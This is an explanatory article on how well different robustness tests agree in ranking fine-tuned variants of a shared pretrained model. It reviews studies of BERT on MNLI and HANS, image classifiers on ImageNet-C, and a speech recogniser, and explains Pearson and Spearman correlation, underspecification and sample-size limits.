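# Correlation Among Robustness Test Scores for Models That Share Pretraining

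## Fine-tuned variants, robustness tests and what it means for scores to agree

Developers commonly build AI models in two stages. They first train a general-purpose network on a very large body of data, then train it further on a much smaller set for a particular job. Many specialised models can start from the same general-purpose network. Researchers compare these models using robustness tests, whose examples deliberately differ from the second-stage training data. The correlation among robustness test scores measures how consistently the models that do better on one test also do better on others.

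A team might have twenty fine-tuned versions of one network that all do about equally well on ordinary held-out data. It ranks them by their scores on a single robustness test and wants to use the top one, but the inputs that version will receive in use won't look much like the test. Would another robustness test have produced the same ranking?

Researchers often assume that a model that does well on one robustness test will do well on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers tend to read a high score on one such test as a sign that the model has found a good solution to the task, though nothing guarantees that a model that copes with one kind of unfamiliar data will cope with another. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a similar assumption, that two benchmarks of the same skill will favour the same models, as often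 untested.

### Base models, variants and seeds

Pretraining produces a base model, and fine-tuning then turns it into a variant. BERT, a language model that appears in many of the studies on this question, was pretrained by filling in hidden words in books and English Wikipedia. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual fine-tuning procedure. Training starts from the base model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), adds one new layer for the task with random weights, and then adjusts the whole network on labelled examples. The large version of BERT has 340 million weights, and the new layer in the paper's experiments had 2,048.

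So many variants share a base model because pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained a smaller BERT 25 times, and each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. Most researchers therefore download one of a few public base models and do only the fine-tuning themselves.

A run is one complete execution of a training procedure. Each run involves random choices, which are determined by a number called the seed. A fine-tuning seed sets the starting weights of the new layer and the order of the training examples. A pretraining seed sets the starting weights of the entire network and the order of the pretraining data. Two runs that differ only in a seed can end with different weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during a run, though some papers also use the word for a finished base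 model that anyone can download.

The usual measure of a variant is its in-distribution score, the score on held-out examples drawn in the same way as the fine-tuning data. A good in-distribution score is good evidence that the variant will do well on more data of that kind, but much weaker evidence about other data, because training can produce many models that score alike in distribution and behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this condition underspecification.

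### Three kinds of robustness test

The literature also calls robustness tests stress tests, challenge sets or out-of-distribution tests. D'Amour and colleagues sort them into three kinds.

A test by subgroup splits an ordinary test set by some feature and scores each part separately. In one example, researchers split the test photographs for a model that classifies skin conditions by the patient's skin type, then computed accuracy within each type. Each part still contains ordinary photographs and differs from the full set only in its mix. The parts can be small, though, and one skin type had just 109 images.

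A test on shifted data uses examples that come from a different source than the training data or have been systematically altered. To test a model that detects eye disease in retinal images, the researchers used pictures from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

The remaining kind of test compares a model's outputs on matched inputs that differ in only one respect. One such test is for models that rate how similar two sentences are. The model rates the similarity of "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and the test subtracts one rating from the other. A model that doesn't associate doctors with either sex should give a difference of about zero.

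Depending on the test, a good score is a high accuracy, a low error rate or a similarity difference near zero. Anyone correlating two tests has to make their scores run in the same direction first, or agreement can show up as a negative correlation.

### MNLI, HANS and ImageNet-C

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which the model labels pairs of sentences, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The correct label is entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. For example, the premise "You outwitted me" and the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me" should be labeled contradiction.

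The usual training set is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It holds about 433,000 sentence pairs, 392,702 of them for training. The premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides and government documents. For each premise, a paid worker wrote three hypotheses, one for each answer. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has two evaluation sets. The matched set covers those five genres and supplies the in-distribution score. The mismatched set covers the other five, so it is also a mild robustness test.

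McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that a model could do well on MNLI by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Among the training pairs where this shortcut applies, they found 2,158 where it gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut.

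Their test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains many pairs on which the shortcut fails. "The judge was paid by the actor" does imply "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, though the words are the same. HANS targets three versions of the shortcut:

- lexical overlap, where the words of the hypothesis all occur in the premise, in any order;
- subsequence, where they occur there as an unbroken string;
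- constituent, where that string is also a grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

For each version of the shortcut, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000 across the three versions. They used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear for these sentences.

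A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, with 100% on one half of the test and 0% on the other. Some studies therefore report only the parts where the shortcut fails, while others report a single average. The same variants can rank differently on the two measures.

The image counterpart is ImageNet-C, which is built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that has long been the standard test of image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used algorithms to corrupt ImageNet's validation images in 15 ways, including random noise, motion blur, snow, fog and pixelation. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. The model under test should never have trained on these corruptions.

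To score a model on one corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The division makes easy and hard corruptions comparable. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. A researcher can use this average or treat the corruptions as separate tests and check whether their scores agree. The tests overlap slightly because the images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs. An image with added noise, for example, also has a little compression damage, which is itself one of the 15 corruptions.

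### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Suppose n variants each have a score x on one test and a score y on another. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the variants. The product in the numerator is positive when a variant is above average on both tests or below average on both, and negative when it is above on one and below on the other. The denominator keeps r between −1 and 1. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that is explained by a straight-line prediction from the other, so a correlation of 0.3 means the prediction explains only 9%.

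Spearman's correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to ranks in place of scores. If no two variants tie, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between variant i's ranks on the two tests. Some studies use a third measure, Kendall's τ, which compares the number of pairs of models that the two tests put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders.

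The choice between Pearson's and Spearman's correlation can matter a great deal when there are few variants. For example, five variants might score 50, 51, 52, 53 and 70 on one test and, in the same order, 43, 42, 41, 40 and 60 on another. Pearson's correlation is then 0.96, while Spearman's is 0. Pearson's is high only because both tests give the fifth variant by far the highest score. They rank the other four in opposite orders. Agreement on the winner might be enough for a team that wants only the best variant, but not for one that needs to trust the whole ranking.

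Pearson's correlation also depends on the scale of the scores. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plots accuracies on the probit scale, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%, because the relationship between accuracies on two tests tends to be closer to a straight line on that scale. Switching to the probit scale changes Pearson's r but not Spearman's ρ, because it preserves the order of the scores.

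### Effective robustness

A model can do well on a robustness test simply because it is better at the task. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% in distribution to 75% on the robustness test, while model B's falls from 90% to 76%. Model B has the higher robustness score, even though it loses 14 points and model A loses 5.

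Their remedy is effective robustness, the robustness score minus the score that the in-distribution score predicts:

effective robustness = robustness score − β(in-distribution score)

The function β is a trend line that Taori and colleagues fit to models with no special treatment for robustness, using a stretched scale like the one above. If the line predicted 70% for model A and 80% for model B, their effective robustness would be +5 and −4 points, and their order would reverse.

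A treatment could raise a model's effective robustness while lowering both of its raw scores, so high effective robustness does not by itself make a model useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in the model's raw robustness score after the treatment.

The correction may do very little for the team with twenty variants. The variants' in-distribution scores are nearly equal, so β predicts nearly the same robustness score for all of them, and the ranking barely changes. The correction matters more when in-distribution scores are far apart.

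### Which models go into the correlation

The correlation between two tests depends on the set of models used to compute it, and can be high in one set and near zero in another. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines agreement between benchmarks relative to a stated set of modelling approaches. Studies of robustness tests use five kinds of model set, each suited to a different question.

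The narrowest group of models consists of variants of one base model that differ only in their fine-tuning seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) made 100 such variants of BERT in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. A correlation between test scores across these variants is a within-base correlation. It shows whether seeds that give higher scores on one test also tend to give higher scores on another.

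Another option is to compare checkpoints of a single run, as Boglioni and colleagues do, to see whether two scores rise and fall together during fine-tuning. Both may rise merely because the model is learning the task, so they compute a partial correlation, the correlation that remains after removing the part of each score that the in-distribution score predicts.

A team may also vary the fine-tuning recipe (the data, settings or method). The correlation then shows whether changes that raise one score tend to raise the other. Unlike a random seed, a recipe is chosen deliberately, and the team may have a particular test in mind. For example, adding HANS-like sentence pairs to the training data is an obvious way to raise a HANS score, but there is no reason to expect it to help with misspelled words.

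Other studies repeat the pretraining as well. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times. With these 100 variants, one can compute within-base correlations and also a between-base correlation, which uses only each base model's average scores. Pooling all the variants mixes the two. Suppose the variants of one base model score around 60% on both tests and those of another score around 70%, with no relation between the tests inside either group. The pooled correlation will be strongly positive, but it won't help someone choose among variants of the same base model.

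In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) compare six modelling approaches on tests of whether a model can recombine familiar words and structures. They train each approach several times, but treat differences between seeds as instability that limits how well any two tests could agree, rather than as the object of study. Like Liu and colleagues, they train afresh on each dataset, so their correlations compare ways of building a model, whereas the team's question is about finished models, each with one fixed set of weights.

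The widest set contains unrelated models, with different designs, sizes, training data and developers. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compute Spearman correlations between 56 benchmarks across 53 models, and the models with published sizes range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion weights. Across such a range, two tests can agree simply because both separate strong models from weak ones. Models from the same family also tend to have related scores, so Desai and colleagues resample whole families, 31 in total, to estimate the uncertainty of their correlations. Counted this way, the team's twenty variants would be one family.

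## One pretrained model fine-tuned many times

McCoy and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning seed across their 100 variants of BERT, so any difference between the variants comes from chance. They fine-tuned each variant for three epochs on the MNLI training set.

The variants behaved very similarly on ordinary held-out data. Their accuracy on the matched MNLI set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two variants gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. Of the set's 9,815 sentence pairs, all 100 variants labelled the same 6,526 correctly and the same 526 incorrectly.

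The variants scored very differently on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on word overlap as a shortcut. One of the widest gaps was on subject-object swaps, such as deciding that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The worst variant got none of these right, the best got 66%, and the average was 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. The range was slightly wider, from 4% to 76%, on sentences like "The tourist by the manager saw the artists", which does not imply that the artists saw the manager.

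HANS has six categories, one for each of the three shortcuts when it gives the right label and one for each when it gives the wrong label. Only one of the six varied dramatically:

| HANS category | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, shortcut right | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 |
| Subsequence, shortcut right | 98% | 100% | 99% | 0 |
| Constituent, shortcut right | 96% | 100% | 99% | 1 |
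| Lexical overlap, shortcut wrong | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Subsequence, shortcut wrong | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent, shortcut wrong | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

The other five look stable mostly because nearly every variant scores close to 100% or close to 0% on them, which leaves little room to differ. Stability also varies within categories, which the averages don't show. In the constituent category, accuracy ranged from 14% to 70% on examples with premises like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which doesn't imply that the senators ran. In the lexical overlap category, which was unstable overall, every variant scored between 0% and 4% on passive sentences.

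So the seed matters a great deal for some kinds of example and hardly at all for others. McCoy and colleagues measured how far the scores spread but did not correlate them, so the team with twenty variants can't yet tell whether a seed that happens to score well on subject-object swaps would also score well on other kinds of example.

The random seed also affects scores in newer models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the researchers fine-tuned five variants for each combination of base model and dataset, then scored them on SORRY-Bench, a test of how readily a model goes along with harmful requests. Fine-tuning made every base model more harmful, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 after the same training, depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the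 spread between seeds was roughly twice the error bar people usually quote.

The size of the spread may depend on the base model. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned seven pretrained models with 14 seeds each and found a significant spread only in models on the boundary between generalising well and badly. The very wide range on subject-object swaps may therefore be partly due to the particular BERT checkpoint that McCoy and colleagues used.

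### The correlation matrix for 100 BERT variants

D'Amour and colleagues did compute the correlations, for their 100 variants of the large BERT fine-tuned on MNLI. The variants, 20 from each of five pretrainings, all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched set. The researchers then ran each variant on HANS and on a suite of tests that Naik, Ravichander and colleagues published in 2018. The suite has six tests:

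- antonym, which swaps a word for its opposite, so that the two sentences contradict each other;
- length mismatch, which pads the premise with a meaningless phrase ("and true is true") several times over;
- negation, which adds an irrelevant phrase containing "not" to the hypothesis;
- word overlap, which adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis;
- spelling error, which introduces typing mistakes;
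- numerical reasoning, which has sentence pairs about quantities.

All except numerical reasoning come in two versions, one made from MNLI's matched genres and one from its mismatched genres. With HANS, that makes 12 sets of scores. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the tests, using the matched version where there are two. The last column gives each test's correlation with ordinary MNLI accuracy.

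| | Length | Negation | Spelling | Word overlap | Numerical | HANS | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.05 |
| Length | | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.33 |
| Negation | | | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Spelling | | | | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.40 |
| Word overlap | | | | | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Numerical | | | | | | 0.0 | 0.18 |
| HANS | | | | | | | 0.07 |

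The highest correlations in the full matrix are between the matched and mismatched versions of the same test. The two versions correlate at 0.8 for both the antonym test and the spelling test. This is to be expected, since the versions differ only in the genre of the underlying sentences. It also shows that the differences between seeds are consistent enough to reappear on new examples. The length mismatch test is an exception, as its two versions correlate at only 0.3.

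Negation and word overlap have the next highest correlation, at 0.4 to 0.5 depending on the versions. Both tests attach an irrelevant phrase to the hypothesis, so a variant that has learned to ignore such phrases should score higher on both. Negation also correlates with spelling errors (0.3 to 0.4) and numerical reasoning (0.3), though it's less clear what those tests have in common with negation.

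Most correlations in the matrix are close to zero. Counting both versions of every test, 48 of the 61 pairings of two different tests have correlations between −0.2 and 0.2. HANS is the least correlated with the other tests. Its correlations with the other 11 sets of scores range from −0.1 to 0.2, and its correlation with the antonym test is zero. The zero correlation is surprising because the antonym pairs, like those in HANS, share nearly all their words and have a correct answer other than entailment. A variant that had stopped relying on word overlap should do better on both.

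The team can use the correlation between two tests to estimate how often they would put a pair of variants in the same order. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a Spearman correlation of 0.8 means that two variants picked at random keep their order about 80% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 67%, and at 0.1 it is 53%, barely better than chance. When the correlation is 0.8, the variant that ranks first out of twenty on one test will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on the other. When the correlation is 0.1, it will score only about 0.2 above.

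Ordinary accuracy, measured on the matched MNLI set, is little help in choosing among the variants either. It correlates most with the two spelling tests, at 0.40 and 0.43, perhaps because a misspelled MNLI pair is otherwise an ordinary one. Its correlation is 0.33 with the matched length test, −0.03 with the mismatched length test, and 0.07 with HANS. It correlates at just 0.11 with accuracy on the mismatched MNLI set, which differs from the matched set only in genre. These correlations are low partly because all the variants fall within one point of each other on MNLI, so their order there reflects tiny differences. Accuracy might be more informative about models 20 points apart.

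The matrix pools variants of five base models whose average scores differ on many of the tests, so its correlations partly reflect differences between base models. Pooling can create a correlation that is absent among the variants of any one base model.

Pooling can also make a correlation look too weak. If the differences between base models on one test are unrelated to their differences on the other, they add variance to both sets of scores but no covariance. When this added variance equals the variance between seeds on both tests, a within-base correlation of 0.5 shows up as 0.25. This probably doesn't explain why HANS correlates so weakly with the other tests. D'Amour and colleagues also report an F statistic for each test, which compares the variation between pretrainings with the variation within them. The value for HANS implies that the base models add only about a fifth as much variance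 as the seeds do. Given that and the figures for the other tests, unrelated differences between base models would shrink a correlation with HANS by at most about 40%, so a strong correlation would still be visible.

The matrix also includes HANS only as a single score. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, a 50-point swing in the lexical overlap category would move the average of all six categories by only about eight points. A single score can therefore hide agreement or disagreement between one part of HANS and another test. Weak correlations can also come from noise in the scores, though the two correlations of 0.8 show that noise doesn't dominate every test.

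### Image classifiers

The image experiments by D'Amour and colleagues are closer to the team's situation because all the variants of one model share a single pretraining. That model is BiT (Big Transfer), a large image classifier that its developers pretrained on about 300 million images. The researchers fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times, changing the seed and doing ten runs with each of three methods of setting the new layer's starting weights. For comparison, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a smaller and older standard network, from scratch on ImageNet.

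They tested both groups on the highest severity of several ImageNet-C corruptions and on ObjectNet. ObjectNet consists of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, and it shares 113 classes with ImageNet. The table shows each group's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Test | BiT, 30 fine-tunings | ResNet-50, 50 trainings |
|---|---|---|
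| ImageNet | 86.2% (0.1) | 75.9% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 55.5% (0.8) | 19.7% (2.4) |
| Contrast | 46.2% (1.9) | 9.1% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 51.5% (0.8) | 10.0% (0.7) |
| Brightness | 72.3% (0.2) | 60.7% (0.3) |
| ObjectNet | 52.0% (0.5) | 25.9% (0.2) |

As with BERT, ordinary accuracy barely varies with the seed, but some robustness scores vary much more. The BiT variants' scores spread about 20 times as widely on images with altered contrast as on ImageNet. Their spread on contrast is also larger than that of the ResNet-50s, even though the BiT variants start from the same pretrained weights and the ResNet-50s share no training. On pixelated images, the ResNet-50s have the larger spread. The two models differ in size, design and data, so these results can't isolate the effect of shared pretraining.

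The correlations were weak in both groups. For every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, and for each corruption paired with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the 95% interval for Pearson's correlation included zero. With only 30 BiT variants, such an interval rules out a strong correlation, but a true correlation of 0.3 could easily produce one. The image results are therefore consistent with the BERT matrix but don't make its estimates much more precise.

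ObjectNet was the exception. Its Spearman correlation with ordinary accuracy was 0.47 for BiT (interval 0.13 to 0.71) and 0.22 for ResNet-50 (interval including zero). ObjectNet images are at least real photographs, so they may require more of the same abilities as the ImageNet test. Still, the variants disagreed more often on individual ObjectNet images. Two BiT variants gave different answers on 6% of ImageNet images and 25% of ObjectNet images, and two ResNet-50s did so on 16% and 51%.

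D'Amour and colleagues also raised several scores together by averaging the predictions of several ResNet-50s. Accuracy rose on ImageNet and on the robustness tests as more networks were added. Improving the whole classifier can therefore raise all the scores, even though they correlate weakly across seeds. Those correlations are low because changing the seed mostly reorders the variants differently on each test. On pixelated images, however, all 50 networks together never beat the best single one.

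### Six seeds of a speech recogniser

A recent speech recognition study shows an even larger contrast between ordinary and unfamiliar data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, which joins an audio encoder to a language model, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. They froze the encoder and the language model's original weights, and trained the component that connects the two along with some small add-on weights. All of these trainable parts started from released values, so the seed could affect training only through the order of the data and through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

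The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Across six seeds, it varied by 0.04 points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers with many accents. The seed with the best LibriSpeech score had the worst Common Voice score. A version of the model with a language model four times as large showed the same pattern over three seeds, with spreads of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

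The study focused mainly on fairness, meaning how unequally the recogniser treats different groups of speakers. One of its measures divides the error rate of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group. The correlation between this ratio and the overall error rate was 0.938 for accent, 0.514 for ethnicity and 0.004 for gender. A team that picked the variant with the lowest overall error would also get one of the smallest accent gaps, but would learn nothing about the gender gap.

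Ginjala and colleagues treat the accent figure as a warning about the measure. The ratio and the overall error rate come from the same recordings, so a seed that does badly mainly on the hardest accents worsens both. After they removed the part of the accent ratio that overall error predicts, only 4% of the variance between seeds remained. A different measure of the ethnicity gap, the difference between the worst and best groups divided by the overall error rate, kept 81%. High agreement between two robustness scores can thus mean that they are largely the same measurement, as with the two versions of the antonym test.

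These correlations are harder to interpret than the spreads because the researchers fitted the relationship over all their runs with 460 hours of data, and some of those runs also differed in how much the model compressed the audio. Six seeds alone would be too few to estimate a correlation reliably.

Attempts to reduce the seed's influence had mixed results. Switching off dropout left 78% of the spread in the main ethnicity measure, so most of it comes from something else, probably the order of the data. Training for three passes over the recordings instead of one made that spread 1.2 times as large. Moving to 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the seed's influence. With 460 hours, the seed moved the fairness scores more than changes in audio compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons, and with 960 hours it did so in six.

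### Underspecification as an explanation

Variants that are very similar on ordinary data behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues attribute this to underspecification, meaning that the training data and procedure leave open how a model should behave on those inputs, so its behavior depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed.

They contrast this with a more familiar explanation, in which models learn a bad habit because it improves their predictions on the training data. One classifier of skin lesions, for example, relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Any model that made the best possible predictions on the training data would have used those marks. If this were the only cause of failure, every well-trained variant would have the same flaw and fail together. Large differences between seeds suggest instead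 that several solutions fit the training data equally well.

HANS seems to contain both situations. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' variants failed on passive sentences, as expected if training on MNLI consistently pushes models towards the wrong answer. On subject-object swaps, some variants got every example wrong and others got most right, which looks like underspecification.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the rate β at which the disease spreads and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

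growth rate = β − 1/D

Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. A disease with transmission rate β = 0.3 and infectious period D = 10 days grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both fit the early data equally well, but the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% for the first and under 5% for the second. Someone fitting the model by computer will get whichever answer is closer to the starting guess. Fine-tuning a network is similar, with hundreds of millions of parameters instead of two and MNLI accuracy in place of early case counts.

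This explains why robustness scores vary, but not why scores on different tests fail to agree. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that training leaves many separate aspects of a model's behavior undetermined, and that the same seed may lead to a good result on one and a bad result on another. If the seed affected only one general trait, such as how much a variant relies on shortcuts, every test would rank the variants in roughly the same order. The near-zero correlations are evidence against this.

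Their mathematical analysis shows how that can happen in a simple network with a random, untrained first layer. Two such networks can have the same error on ordinary data while computing very different functions. The researchers designed a small shift of the inputs to hurt one particular network. It roughly tripled that network's error but hardly affected another network with different random weights. Each network has its own weak spots, so a test that hits one network's weak spot reveals little about how the others rank. An ordinary robustness test, which isn't designed to hurt a particular network, may not single out one variant as clearly.

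There's some evidence that real models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model differ in meaningful ways. D'Amour and colleagues compared 20 versions of a single BERT model, each fine-tuned to rate sentence similarity. The main pattern in how their ratings differed accounted for 22% of the variation. At its extremes, this pattern matched gender stereotypes about jobs, with some variants treating "a woman" and "a mechanic" as a contradiction and others not. Tests that all target these stereotypes should rank the variants similarly. But the pattern didn't account for most of the variation, so a test of some other behaviour might rank the variants differently.

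### Do variants fall into groups that share a shortcut?

McCoy and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning has many equally good solutions, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. If there were only a few such solutions, each with its own shortcut, variants would fall into groups. Tests of the same shortcut would then separate the same variants from the rest, so their results would agree.

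Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for groups of this kind among the same 100 variants. Since all of them share one base model, this is a true within-base study. The method relies on mixing weights. Take two variants, A and B, and form a new network in which every weight is a blend, for instance 30% of its value in A and 70% of its value in B. Then measure the new network's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, on ordinary MNLI examples. If the loss stays low for every blend, A and B lie in the same valley. If it rises in between, a ridge separates them. The height of the ridge is

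barrier(A, B) = the largest value, over all α from 0 to 1, of L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)]

where L is the loss and α is the share of A in the blend. Juneja and colleagues used a slightly stricter measure, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between A and B. They computed it for all pairs of variants and sorted the variants into groups separated by ridges.

The variants fell into two groups, one of 88 and one of 12. Average accuracy on the difficult lexical overlap examples of HANS was 30% in the larger group and 10% in the smaller. The sorting used no HANS examples, so the shape of the loss on ordinary data was related to behaviour on a robustness test.

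On HANS, variants that did well on the difficult subsequence examples also tended to do well on the difficult lexical overlap examples. But variants that did well on the difficult constituent examples tended to belong to the small group, and to do worse on MNLI and on most other parts of HANS. So even within HANS, whose three shortcuts are closely related, the variant that does best on one part can do poorly on another.

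Juneja and colleagues suggest that the large group has learned something about grammar and misuses it. A variant that recognises a clause inside the premise may wrongly infer that the clause must be true. They think the small group treats sentences as unordered bags of words, and avoids the mistake only because it doesn't detect clauses. This conjecture is incomplete, because every word of a constituent hypothesis also appears in the premise, so a variant that relied only on shared words should get those examples wrong as well.

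They also found that, for each shortcut, variants that did better where the shortcut fails did worse where it works. A variant that answers "entailment" less often gains on one half of HANS and loses on the other, so the changes partly cancel out in an average over all of HANS. This could be one reason why the single HANS score in D'Amour and colleagues' matrix correlates so weakly with the other scores, although that matrix uses a larger BERT.

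The small group could just be worse overall. Its average MNLI accuracy is 83.9%, against 84.4% for the large group, and half a point is a lot when all the variants lie within about one point. Juneja and colleagues considered this and point to the constituent examples, where variants with lower MNLI accuracy tend to do better, a reversal that general quality can't explain. They concede, however, that the groups also differ on ordinary data, and that they used the same MNLI examples to form the groups and to measure their accuracy.

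Group membership explains only a little under 30% of the variance in lexical overlap scores, based on the two groups' sizes, averages and spreads. Within the large group, these scores still had a standard deviation of 11 points, so even if all twenty of the team's variants belonged to that group, their scores would still differ widely.

Fine-tuned models do not always form clear groups. Juneja and colleagues found two groups among 100 BERTs fine-tuned to detect duplicate questions, but the groups' average scores on a test with scrambled word order were only about one point apart. Among 48 BERTs fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, only one was separate from the rest, and it had the best score on sentences from unfamiliar sources. Variants of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design and longer pretraining, showed no clear groups on MNLI and did better than the BERTs on the lexical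 overlap examples. The two groups on MNLI may therefore be specific to BERT, or to models with relatively little pretraining.

Later work has also cast doubt on the idea that each solution is a separate mechanism. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) took one BERT fine-tuned on MNLI and removed half of its parts in 12 different ways, each time choosing the parts so that the remaining network matched the full one as closely as possible. All 12 reduced networks stayed within about 3% of the full model's MNLI accuracy, but they did well on different parts of HANS. One got 41% of the subject-object swaps and 18% of the "if"-clause examples right, while another got 20% and 50%.

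All of these reduced networks shared the same nine attention heads, small components that relate words to one another. The networks should have had little in common if the full model contained rival solutions. Four of the nine heads mainly link words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis, as the word-overlap shortcut would require. Networks cut to 30% of their parts kept all nine heads and failed on almost all of the difficult HANS examples. During fine-tuning, the nine heads were in place before the model began to do well on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model learns the shortcut early and later adds components that build on it and correct it.

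That would explain weak agreement between tests even without separate groups. If different added components correct the shortcut for different kinds of sentence, a variant can acquire the ones that help with swaps but not those that help with "if" clauses. Bhaskar and colleagues compared reduced copies of one variant, so the idea that seeds differ in the same way is still a guess.

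## Whether the weak correlations are real or caused by noise

Two robustness tests can measure much the same thing and still show a correlation near zero. There may be too few variants to reveal the relationship, the variants may be too alike, or the scores may be mostly noise. The team with twenty variants would want to know whether noise is the cause, because a longer test can reduce noise but won't raise the correlation if the scores would be unrelated even without it.

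### How many variants a correlation needs

Even if two tests are unrelated, their correlation across a limited number of variants will rarely be exactly zero. To find out how far it could stray by chance, statisticians first transform it:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

Across repeated samples of n variants, z roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3), so about 95% of samples fall within 1.96/√(n − 3) of the true value. For 30 variants and two unrelated tests, that range is ±0.377, which converts back to a correlation of ±0.36. The correlation range is ±0.20 for 100 variants and ±0.44 for the team's 20. Spearman's correlation behaves much the same way near zero.

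If the true correlation between two kinds of image corruption were 0.3, a sample of 30, the number of BiT fine-tunings, would give a confidence interval that includes zero about 64% of the time. Detecting that correlation 80% of the time would take a sample of about 85.

The matrix for 100 BERT variants is more precise, but its margin of error is somewhat wider than ±0.20. That figure assumes the variants are independent, but they share only five base models, and chance differences among those models can make unrelated tests correlate. Roughly accounting for how much the base models differ on each test widens the margin to about ±0.3 for HANS and the negation test, and to about ±0.5 for negation and spelling errors. The matrix still rules out a strong link between HANS and the other tests, but the correlation of 0.4 between negation and spelling errors could be due to chance differences among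 the five base models.

### Variants with nearly equal accuracy

A correlation also shrinks when the models in the sample are very similar. Suppose that robustness and ordinary accuracy correlate at R across a broad set of models, and that the spread of accuracy among one team's variants is a fraction u of the spread in the broad set. If the variants scatter around the same trend line as the other models, their correlation is

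r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

For example, the broad set might have a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 5 points in accuracy. Among variants with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, typical of BERT on MNLI, the correlation would be 0.10.

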